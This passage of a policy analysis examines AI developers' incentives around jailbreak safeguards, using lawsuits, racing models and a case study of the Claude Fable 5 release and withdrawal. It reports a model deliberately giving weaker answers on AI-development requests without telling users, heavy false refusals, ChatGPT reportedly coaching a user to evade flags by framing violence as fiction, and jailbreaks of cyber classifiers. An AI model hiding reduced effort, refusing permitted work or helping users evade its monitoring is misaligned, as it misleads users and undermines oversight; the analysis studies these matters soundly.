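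By contrast, when a developer refuses to help a stranger make a nerve agent, a customer benefits only as a member of the public, and gets that benefit whether or not they pay for it.

Most buyers can't run thousands of test attacks, so they may not know which agent resists prompt injection better. And a hijacked agent can leak records that belong to the customer's clients, who had no say in the purchase. Still, if developers cared only about sales, we'd expect them to work much harder on prompt injection than on misuse.

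Anthropic doesn't fit that prediction well. Its 2025 weapons classifiers added substantially to its computing costs, and most of the people they protect aren't its customers. Customers' willingness to pay for their own safety doesn't explain that spending, so the company must have had another motive, such as conviction, reputation or the expectation of regulation.

### Racing and reputation

Competition can make companies take risks even when a disaster would ruin them too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety level is highest wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success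 at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance, which gives

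s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

With two teams, and with μ and e both equal to 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, neither cuts safety at all. If the two original teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

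The pressure to loosen jailbreak safeguards depends heavily on μ, which is large when skill matters more than cutting corners. Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers would refuse very few queries, so a rival can't win many customers by loosening similar ones and, under the model, should face little pressure to do so. The pressure should be stronger in computer security, where safeguards interrupt ordinary work, and on a company that hasn't yet paid to build good classifiers, since not building them saves money and time.

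The model fits chatbots poorly in other ways. It has one race with one prize, and only the winner's system can do damage. In reality, several companies sell chatbots at the same time for years, and attackers may choose one made by the company in fifth place.

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, suggest that companies feel the pressure unequally. In their model, an established company competes with a newcomer. Each trains a linear regression, a simple statistical model, and decides how much of its training data to label for performance and how much for safety. Each seeks the best performance possible without exceeding a limit on safety violations, beyond which its reputation suffers. The researchers assume that the established company has the stricter limit, because regulators watch large developers more closely and more users find more failures, including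 jailbreaks.

The newcomer can then match the established company with a finite amount of data, even if the established company has an unlimited amount. Training partly for safety lowers the established company's performance, and more data can't make up the loss. Jagadeesan and colleagues also model an established company with limited data and a newcomer with no safety limit, using a scaling figure estimated from real language models. When the established company's dataset is small, the newcomer needs about as much data. In a middle range, if the established company collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only about 8 times as much to keep up. Beyond that range, the newcomer needs no more data, even if the established company keeps collecting it. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as the two companies' safety limits get closer, or as safety and performance conflict less.

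If this is right, reputation makes the largest developers careful but also helps less careful ones compete with them, and attackers can switch to the newcomer as easily as customers can. But this result depends on the model's untested assumption that reputational damage is unequal. The model also estimates how much data a newcomer needs, but not how much harm anyone suffers or what limits companies would choose. And if classifiers have nearly removed the conflict between safety and helpfulness for weapons questions, a newcomer gains little from being lax on those questions.

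### What developers have paid so far

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death lawsuits (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Few of the prominent cases over harm from chatbots depend on a jailbreak, and the main ones are undecided.

| Case | Did it involve a jailbreak? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
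| Tumbler Ridge shooting, 41 suits against OpenAI | Possibly, but the main claim is failure to warn police | OpenAI sought dismissal in November 2026; hearing on moving the case to Canada due December 17 |
| Florida State University shooting, several suits against OpenAI | No | OpenAI sought dismissal of the amended suits in November 2026 |
| Eight US states' suits against OpenAI | No, they concern marketing and design | Begun October 14, 2026 |
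| Grok's sexualized images, UK | No | No provisional finding as of October 2026 |
| Grok's sexualized images, EU | No | Investigation open in December 2026 |

The closest case is Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian town where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account the previous June over violent content, but a second account stayed open. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT told the user of that account how to avoid further flags by presenting violent scenes as fiction. That would be an unusual jailbreak, because the model supplied the technique. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a judge ordered on December 3 that most of the conversations go into the public record, so the public may soon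 be able to check this account of them.

But the families and the government of British Columbia mainly complain that OpenAI flagged the first account and never told the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) sets out both sides. The plaintiffs say that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case didn't meet its threshold for contacting them. It also argues that it had no duty to warn anyone, that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, and that product liability law doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service.

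The Florida suits describe a more ordinary exchange. The family of one victim alleges that ChatGPT told the accused gunman how to operate his weapons and when the campus would be busiest (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*). OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave facts anyone could find in public sources, an argument that critics of refusals also make. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports OpenAI's latest request for dismissal in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

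Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI also says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, by contrast, the plaintiffs rely on what OpenAI's own monitoring found. If courts hold developers responsible only for what they noticed, a developer could reduce its liability by monitoring less. That would be a bad outcome if, as Anthropic thinks, monitoring should catch the jailbreaks that classifiers miss. Courts could avoid it by treating poor monitoring as a fault in itself. The Florida plaintiffs make this kind of claim when they argue that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

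A jailbreak may even help a developer in court. In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. SFist's *Widow Sues ChatGPT For Aiding Gunman In Florida State Mass University Shooting* (2026) mentions an August 2025 suit over a teenage boy's suicide, apparently this one, which accused OpenAI of making its safeguards too easy to get around. OpenAI blamed Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, among other things. That defence becomes more persuasive the harder a user has worked to evade a safeguard, so h could be lower for jailbreaks than for harm that follows a plain request. But a court might equally decide that a safeguard a teenager can evade is defective. Until courts rule on this, a victory for the Florida families would be weak evidence of what a developer will pay for a jailbreak.

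The eight states' suits have even less to do with jailbreaks. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). These claims depend partly on what OpenAI promised, so they would be harder to bring against a developer that promised very little.

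Users did not need a jailbreak to get sexual images from Grok either. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked the chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children, and it did. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that simple text prompts were enough, and puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more. Ofcom, the UK media regulator, opened an investigation in January. In October, it said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had broken the law. The investigation covers X's duties as a platform, such as assessing the risk of illegal content and handling users' reports. A company that sold the same model without running a social network might not have those duties.

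The EU can impose much larger penalties than it has so far. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts only three companies fined under the Digital Services Act, which the EU has enforced since 2023: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million, for other failings). A fine of that size would make a company take sexualized images seriously. But both that fine and 6% of nearly any company's turnover are tiny compared with the damage in the trillion-dollar example.

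### Costs that arrive without a verdict

Companies respond to pressure before they are penalized. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, stopped UK users from generating pornography with its standalone Grok app before Ofcom had made any finding, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. OpenAI says it has improved how it detects repeat offenders and escalates threats since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, although no court has ruled against it in that case. Developers also have the example of Meta, which juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found liable in March 2026 for harms to children.

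Liability alone may understate developers' incentives. A company with government customers may also lose contracts over an embarrassing failure, and one scandal could bring regulation that costs more than any lawsuit. These costs needn't be proportional to the harm. If the jailbreak behind Fable 5's suspension was as minor as Anthropic says, h was greater than 1 in that case.

This is a good reply for harms that people can see and connect to a named product. Grok published its images under its own account, and police could read the Florida suspect's conversations. But a competent hacker who uses a jailbroken model to write an exploit doesn't mention it afterwards. The victim may never learn which model helped, and the developer's reputation can't suffer if nobody traces the attack to its model.

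Reputation can't solve the problem Shavell describes either, because a company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, whether through damages, fines or departing customers. But executives can also go to prison, and Shavell notes that this fear may deter people who would otherwise risk only their assets. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting. Employees and executives may also not want to contribute to a disaster, which would explain Anthropic's spending on weapons classifiers even if penalties played no part.

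### Evidence that private costs track social costs

If developers pay in proportion to the harm they allow, a developer with weak safeguards should pay more than one with strong safeguards after a similar attack. The lawsuits so far can't show whether this happens, because nearly all the prominent ones are against one company and none has established how good its safeguards should have been. A few verdicts on actual jailbreaks would help, especially if juries heard how much time or money the attacker needed.

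FAR.AI's leaderboard offers a quicker test, because it shows customers, insurers and regulators which developers' models are easiest to break. If these groups care, those developers should lose contracts, pay higher premiums or fix the problems within months. Someone could check by repeating the same attacks after six months. If the weak models were still just as easy to break and their developers had lost nothing, it would be hard to argue that reputation substitutes for liability.

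Comparing what each developer spends on preventing prompt injection and on preventing misuse would also help. A developer that responds mainly to its customers' losses will put most of its money into preventing prompt injection. One that invests heavily in both must either expect to pay for harm to outsiders or care about that harm anyway.

Even a long record of pricing small accidents well doesn't show that anyone could pay for a catastrophe. To find out, we would have to compare the plausible damage with the developer's assets and insurance, plus whatever its investors or partners had agreed to cover.

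## Claude Fable 5: one release under both pressures

Customers and testers complained about false refusals as soon as Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government responded to a jailbreak with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether. Between July and November, Anthropic tightened its cyber safeguards once and loosened them twice. It also loosened its biology safeguards twice.

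### Why the launch safeguards were so broad

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted security organizations, so the safeguards had to keep its hacking skills from the public. In one test described in its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gave several models known bugs in the Firefox browser and asked for a working exploit. Mythos 5 without safeguards produced one in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Blocked cyber requests typically go to Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, so an attacker who can't get past the classifiers gets no more help than before Fable 5's release.

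The cyber classifiers have the same two-stage design as Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers. Serious hacking takes many steps, so Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks the model carries out on its own. On one exploit-writing benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs after an average of 27 turns.

Anthropic reported that outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. One partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic expected the classifiers to survive only "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", so it also needs monitoring to catch attackers who get through.

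In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards by moving people from other teams. It could also have waited until the classifiers were more precise, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) estimates that this would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The false refusals therefore resulted partly from launching early. The company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on June 1, which may have made waiting less attractive.

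### The safety margin and the three classes of jailbreak

Fable 5 has a safety margin around ambiguous and harmful cyber requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get an answer. For example, a programmer might ask why a login page crashes when someone enters a long password. The question is almost certainly innocent, but the answer might reveal a bug that an attacker could use, so the classifier might block it.

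Blocking that question annoys the programmer, but with this margin the classifier will probably still block a harmful request that it mistakes for a somewhat milder one. The margin also keeps many jailbreaks from reaching anything dangerous.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock:

- A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests in the safety margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of harmful help. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity, because the technique doesn't carry over to the attacker's other tasks.
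- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior.

Anthropic expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. At the end of June, it said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

These classes depend on where Anthropic draws its lines. When it widens the margin, the model refuses some requests it used to answer, and getting it to answer them then counts as a jailbreak. A stricter model can therefore have more jailbreaks than a lax one, most of them minor, so you can't tell which is safer just by counting them.

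A jailbreak's class also depends on what people have tried to do with it. Someone who uses a technique only to find simple bugs has demonstrated a minor jailbreak, even if the same technique would get Fable 5 to write ransomware.

### Three days of complaints

At launch, the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but some users ran into them constantly. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from independent testing organizations. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

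Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, first letting Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions and then counting every block as a failure. The overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of those questions, because Opus 4.8 answered roughly that share correctly in its place. The restriction made Fable 5 nearly useless to a biochemist, though a software company could have used the model for weeks without noticing it.

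Testers also had to search separate logs to find out which model they had tested, because Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 there rather than in the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days.

thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of blocked biology questions as "sometimes comically" broad, though he still thought it was the best model available. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman reports.

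The complaint that got the fastest response was about a restriction on help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. The 319-page system card disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers to these requests without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with poorer safeguards.

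Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy made it much more plausible that AI companies had hyped safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

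Anthropic gave in the day after launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. The company replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to an Opus model and revised the system card on June 11. It kept the restriction itself and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The critics objected mainly to the secrecy, which also makes a false refusal more harmful. A researcher who knows that a model has refused can try another one, but a researcher who gets a quietly weakened answer may build on it for weeks. In the expected-cost rule, B should therefore be much higher for a hidden limit than for a visible one.

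Cybersecurity experts, by contrast, warned that the safeguards might not be sufficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed he had used several AI agents to write prompts that got useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives from the model.

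Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had talked the model out of refusing, which doesn't disable the separate classifiers. The distinction between the model's refusals and the classifiers is sound, but the public had only Anthropic's word that the answers were harmless.

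### The withdrawal

The US Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time government intervention led a company to suspend general access to a model.

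The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) says that Amazon took the report to the Commerce Department before telling Anthropic, although Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside investor. It also says that Amazon delivered the report only hours before the shutdown, which is hard to reconcile with NDTV's account of about a day of talks between Anthropic and officials beforehand.

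Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter didn't explain the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government did this to every developer. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, called the order "nuts".

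Businesses in finance, health care and critical infrastructure lost, without warning, a model they had built into their daily operations. Some observers asked whether companies should depend on a supplier that the government could shut down overnight. Investors seem to have been calmer. The Miami Herald cites a fall of only about 3.7% in a contract that let traders bet on Anthropic's value before its listing.

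### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic mainly argues that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

If this is correct, Amazon's results gave attackers almost nothing new. But the vulnerabilities in the report were easy enough for weaker models to find, so finding them doesn't show whether the technique also unlocked Fable 5's extra ability. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on bugs that Opus 4.8 misses. The Firefox results suggest that the two models would differ on plenty of hard tasks.

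The jailbreak also fits Anthropic's classes less neatly than the company suggests. Anthropic described the behavior as routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked only out of caution, which sounds like the safety margin. But the same post lists finding vulnerabilities as an ambiguous request, one step closer to harmful. Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak is loose enough to include ambiguous requests, but the exploit demonstration is harder to fit under it. For that demonstration, the evidence from weaker models is more persuasive than the label.

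*Fable's Return and Fallout* says more bluntly that Amazon's researchers got information about how to conduct a cyberattack. It comes from Andrew Ng's company and discloses that Ng sits on Amazon's board. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read the Amazon paper, thought the researchers had made an ordinary defensive request. She is the best independent source, though Anthropic had asked for her opinion.

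Officials have said much less about the technical details. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. David Sacks questioned how a jailbreak of such a powerful model could be minor but didn't explain what this one had unlocked. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in late June of "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, and announced on July 1 that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

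Anthropic says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This secondhand account is the closest thing to an official technical judgment. If the center thought that of the old safeguards, the jailbreak alone is an odd reason to take the model off the market. Officials may have cared more about their suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

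The jailbreak was probably minor, judging by the public evidence. But most of that evidence comes from the company that wanted its model back, and a classified or unpublished finding could change that conclusion.

### The price of the return

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to a set of US organizations, while the public version stayed off for five more days. Officials seem to have cared more about knowing who the users were than about how strong the safeguards were.

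Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier for the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked that technique more than 99% of the time, and Anthropic said the few answers that got through weren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on the technique.

Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false refusals during routine coding and debugging. If the company was right that free or cheaper models could do the same work, the classifier prevented very little harm, and the expected-cost rule would hardly justify any extra false refusals. The classifier still made sense for Anthropic because it helped get the model back on sale.

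Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had got worse. They reported tighter restrictions on coding tasks, which Anthropic had warned about, and blocks on basic biology questions. Fable 5 had been sending most biology questions to Opus 4.8 since launch, so some of these users may have only just noticed an old restriction.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards and to quickly share information about significant jailbreaks. It invited security researchers to report new jailbreaks and began drafting an industry scale for rating their severity.

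### Looser limits from August to November

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the list of what to block and allow, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

Most of the benefit went to people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, and to doctors and nurses. Professional biologists gained much less, because Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. By then that model was Opus 5, a better substitute than Opus 4.8. Anthropic defended the remaining block by pointing out that legitimate research can require dangerous materials. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic parts of snake venom.

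It is hard to tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a narrower safety margin. Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which would let it block fewer harmless requests without missing more attacks. Its diagram also shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous end, so the model now answers requests from the old margin. The company checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but that check doesn't measure how long a skilled attacker would need to beat the new version compared with the old one.

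Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises Claude Code users about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits, test a network by attacking it, or scan compiled programs still went to an Opus model.

In June, Amazon's researchers needed a jailbreak mainly to find vulnerabilities. By September, any customer could ask for this directly, and only the exploit demonstration would still have required a jailbreak. Anthropic also described the 60% as a reduction in false positives, but in June it had blocked vulnerability searches on purpose because it considered them ambiguous. Reclassifying them as acceptable reduces the number of false positives without making the classifier more accurate.

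Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired two outside organizations to test its cyber safeguards and had a third run automated attacks. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, which is reassuring about the worst cases, but a fairly serious jailbreak could still fall short of critical. Anthropic also found that the underlying model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, so the safeguards relied more on the classifiers.

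Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

Together, the announcements would mean 84% fewer cyber blocks than just before Fable 5.1 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) and 91% fewer biology blocks than at launch (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09). These figures are rough because Anthropic measured different products at different times. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing, penetration testing and most biology research, and customers who need those must apply for verified access.

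Anthropic changed how it limits help with AI development. During training, it held back Fable 5.2's progress on a few skills, such as designing language models and speeding up the code that runs on AI chips, instead of detecting such requests and switching models. Anthropic says the model is about as good at these skills as Opus 5.5. It disclosed this limit publicly, as it had the one in June. A user who runs into the limit still sees no notice, but the model is now answering as well as it can.

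### Who moved the limits?

| Date | Change | Effect on false refusals | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Very broad cyber and biology classifiers | Large increase | Anthropic's wish to launch early and safely |
| June 10–11 | Hidden AI-development limit becomes visible | Possible small increase | AI researchers |
| July 1 | Classifier for the Amazon technique | Increase of unknown size | US government |
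| August 7 | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Complaints, better engineering |
| September 1 | Vulnerability searches allowed, more precise cyber classifier | About 60% fewer cyber interruptions | Complaints, better engineering |
| November | Fable 5.2 safeguards | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks | Unclear |

There is some evidence that customers pushed Anthropic to refuse less, whether or not the government pushed it to refuse more. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives no cancellation figures, but it reports that users of a company that routes requests between AI models wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. The company's founder, Joseph Perla, has a business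 interest in customers wanting to switch models.

On the day it launched Fable 5, before most customers had tried it, Anthropic promised to narrow the safeguards. It might therefore have released the same biology classifier in August even if nobody had complained. The largest increase in false refusals also came from Anthropic's own decision to launch with overly broad safeguards. Waiting for the new classifier, which arrived 59 days after launch, would have meant giving up about two months of sales, so launching with the broad safeguards may have been more profitable.

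The disruption from the shutdown is another reason to doubt a simple explanation based on customers. People could still use Opus 4.8 while Fable 5 was unavailable, so the suspension was roughly equivalent to a fallback in every session for 19 days. At the launch rate of 5% of sessions, the classifiers would have taken 380 days to cause as many fallbacks. A company that expected another such order would have good reason to keep a wide margin for years. Anthropic instead allowed vulnerability searches two months after the model came back. It may have thought another order unlikely now that officials would see its models before release, or it may have feared losing customers more than this calculation implies.

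Anthropic is also the source of nearly every number here, including the 5%, the 99%, the 85% and both 60% figures. The main exceptions are the benchmark testers' results, which show much higher refusal rates in some subjects. Anthropic published percentages when false refusals fell, but only a general warning when they rose in July. It said each looser version was still robust but didn't say how many hours or how much money it took to break, so outsiders can't calculate how much protection the company gave up for customers' convenience.

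Even with better numbers, Fable 5 would be a poor guide to other companies. It ranked at or near the top of most independent tests at launch, so customers who left because of refusals usually had to accept a weaker model. A fifth-ranked developer with the same margin might lose far more business. The government also put pressure on OpenAI, which had to give officials a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, but no other developer had to withdraw a leading model from the whole market.

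Anthropic might not be able to isolate the effect of refusals using its own sales records either. When it loosened the cyber safeguards in September, it also released a better model, cut the typical bill by about 25% and let eligible businesses avoid the 30-day data retention. A customer who stayed or came back could have done so for any of those reasons.

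## Giving different customers different limits

Anthropic mostly tightened and loosened Fable 5's safeguards for all its customers at once. But a security team refused help while responding to an attack loses far more than someone who asked out of curiosity, and a bank is less likely to be planning a hack than a stranger with a new account. A developer can use these differences by giving blocked customers a weaker model's answer, loosening the limits for customers it has checked, or blocking less and looking for misuse afterwards.

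### Fallback

With a fallback, a blocked request goes to a less capable model instead of getting a refusal. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model Anthropic released in July 2026, sends cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8 when a two-stage classifier like Fable 5's flags them. The classifier checks everything Opus 5 reads, including files, search results and connected tools, so an innocent question could trigger a fallback if answering it requires opening a file full of attack code.

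In the expected-cost rule, fallback lowers B, the cost of blocking a harmless request. If the weaker answer is worth three quarters as much to the customer, B in the earlier invented example falls from $1 to 25 cents. The stricter threshold then becomes worthwhile once the average missed attack does about $2,060 of harm, down from $8,250. A developer that follows the rule will block more requests once it has a decent fallback, which may be one reason Anthropic accepted such a wide safety margin for Fable 5.

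Attackers also get the older, weaker model's answer. This does no extra harm if that model is already on sale, but the developer has to keep it running.

Customers lose more if they don't know about the switch. When an agent works overnight, nobody reads an on-screen notice, so the developer should also send it in a form that the customer's software can act on, perhaps by pausing the job or trying another supplier.

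Billing matters because the stronger model can cost much more. On a coding test run by Cursor, which makes programming software, Fable 5 at its highest setting cost $17.32 per task and Opus 5 cost $8.23, with nearly equal scores. A customer charged Fable's price for an Opus answer would be overpaying. Charging the lower price after the switch only partly fixes this, because the customer has already paid for the earlier steps and the second model has to read the whole conversation again.

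Fallback also makes benchmarks harder to interpret, because the score combines answers from two models. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Opus 5 scored 61 and "Fable 5 with fallback" scored 60. Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the index's tasks in place of Fable 5 in June, so substitutions could easily explain a one-point gap. A company that builds on Fable 5 likewise needs to test its software with Fable 5, with the fallback model, and with a switch between them halfway through a job.

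A more ambitious scheme uses a router that reads each request and chooses the model likely to handle it most safely. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested such routers on HELM Safety, a set of harmful requests with answers from 44 models. They trained each router on some categories of harm and tested it on others, then compared it with the simpler method of always using the model that had been safest on the training categories. The routers were slightly safer on average, but the median difference was zero. In 82% to 91% of the tests, the router sent every request to the model that the simpler method used.

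Routing did no better on cost. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the cheapest setup at each level of harm was usually a single cheap model, not a router. On AgentDojo, a test of agents facing prompt injection, even a perfect router that chose a model before the injection arrived would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points.

These results weaken the case for a router that predicts which model will behave best. They are weaker evidence against Anthropic's fallback, which doesn't need that prediction and relies on the second model being too weak to add much danger. Using one very cautious model for everybody also has a drawback, since the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

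Bhatti and Vaddina used logged runs to simulate a system that hands a task to a fallback model when the first model detects a prompt injection. An attacker who had learned to make the injection harder to detect could raise or lower the total harm, depending on which model took over. A developer should therefore test how well its fallback model resists prompt injection before giving it half-finished tasks.

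### Verified access

Verified access loosens particular safeguards for customers who prove who they are, describe their work and accept extra security rules. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models were often refusing requests from many defenders when OpenAI introduced its current tiers in August.

OpenAI started the program in February as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic ran two programs. Project Glasswing gave Mythos models to organizations that secure critical software, and the original Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic merged the two programs on October 6 into one with three tiers.

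| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Target for approval | Users per organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Organizations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days | No default limit |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organizations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer | 75 |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organizations that test critical systems | Test attacks on power grids, flight systems and similar | None | 25 |
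| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models | None published | None published |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on newer models, plus special cyber models | None published | None published |

Nobody outside the companies can say how many customers these programs have admitted. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organizations had Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI was planning that month to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. These figures suggest that OpenAI wanted a much larger program, but they don't show how many people it admitted.

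Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individual applicants to show a government photo ID, and they may also have to take a live selfie. A red team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and its organization must run background checks and use company-controlled devices. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key.

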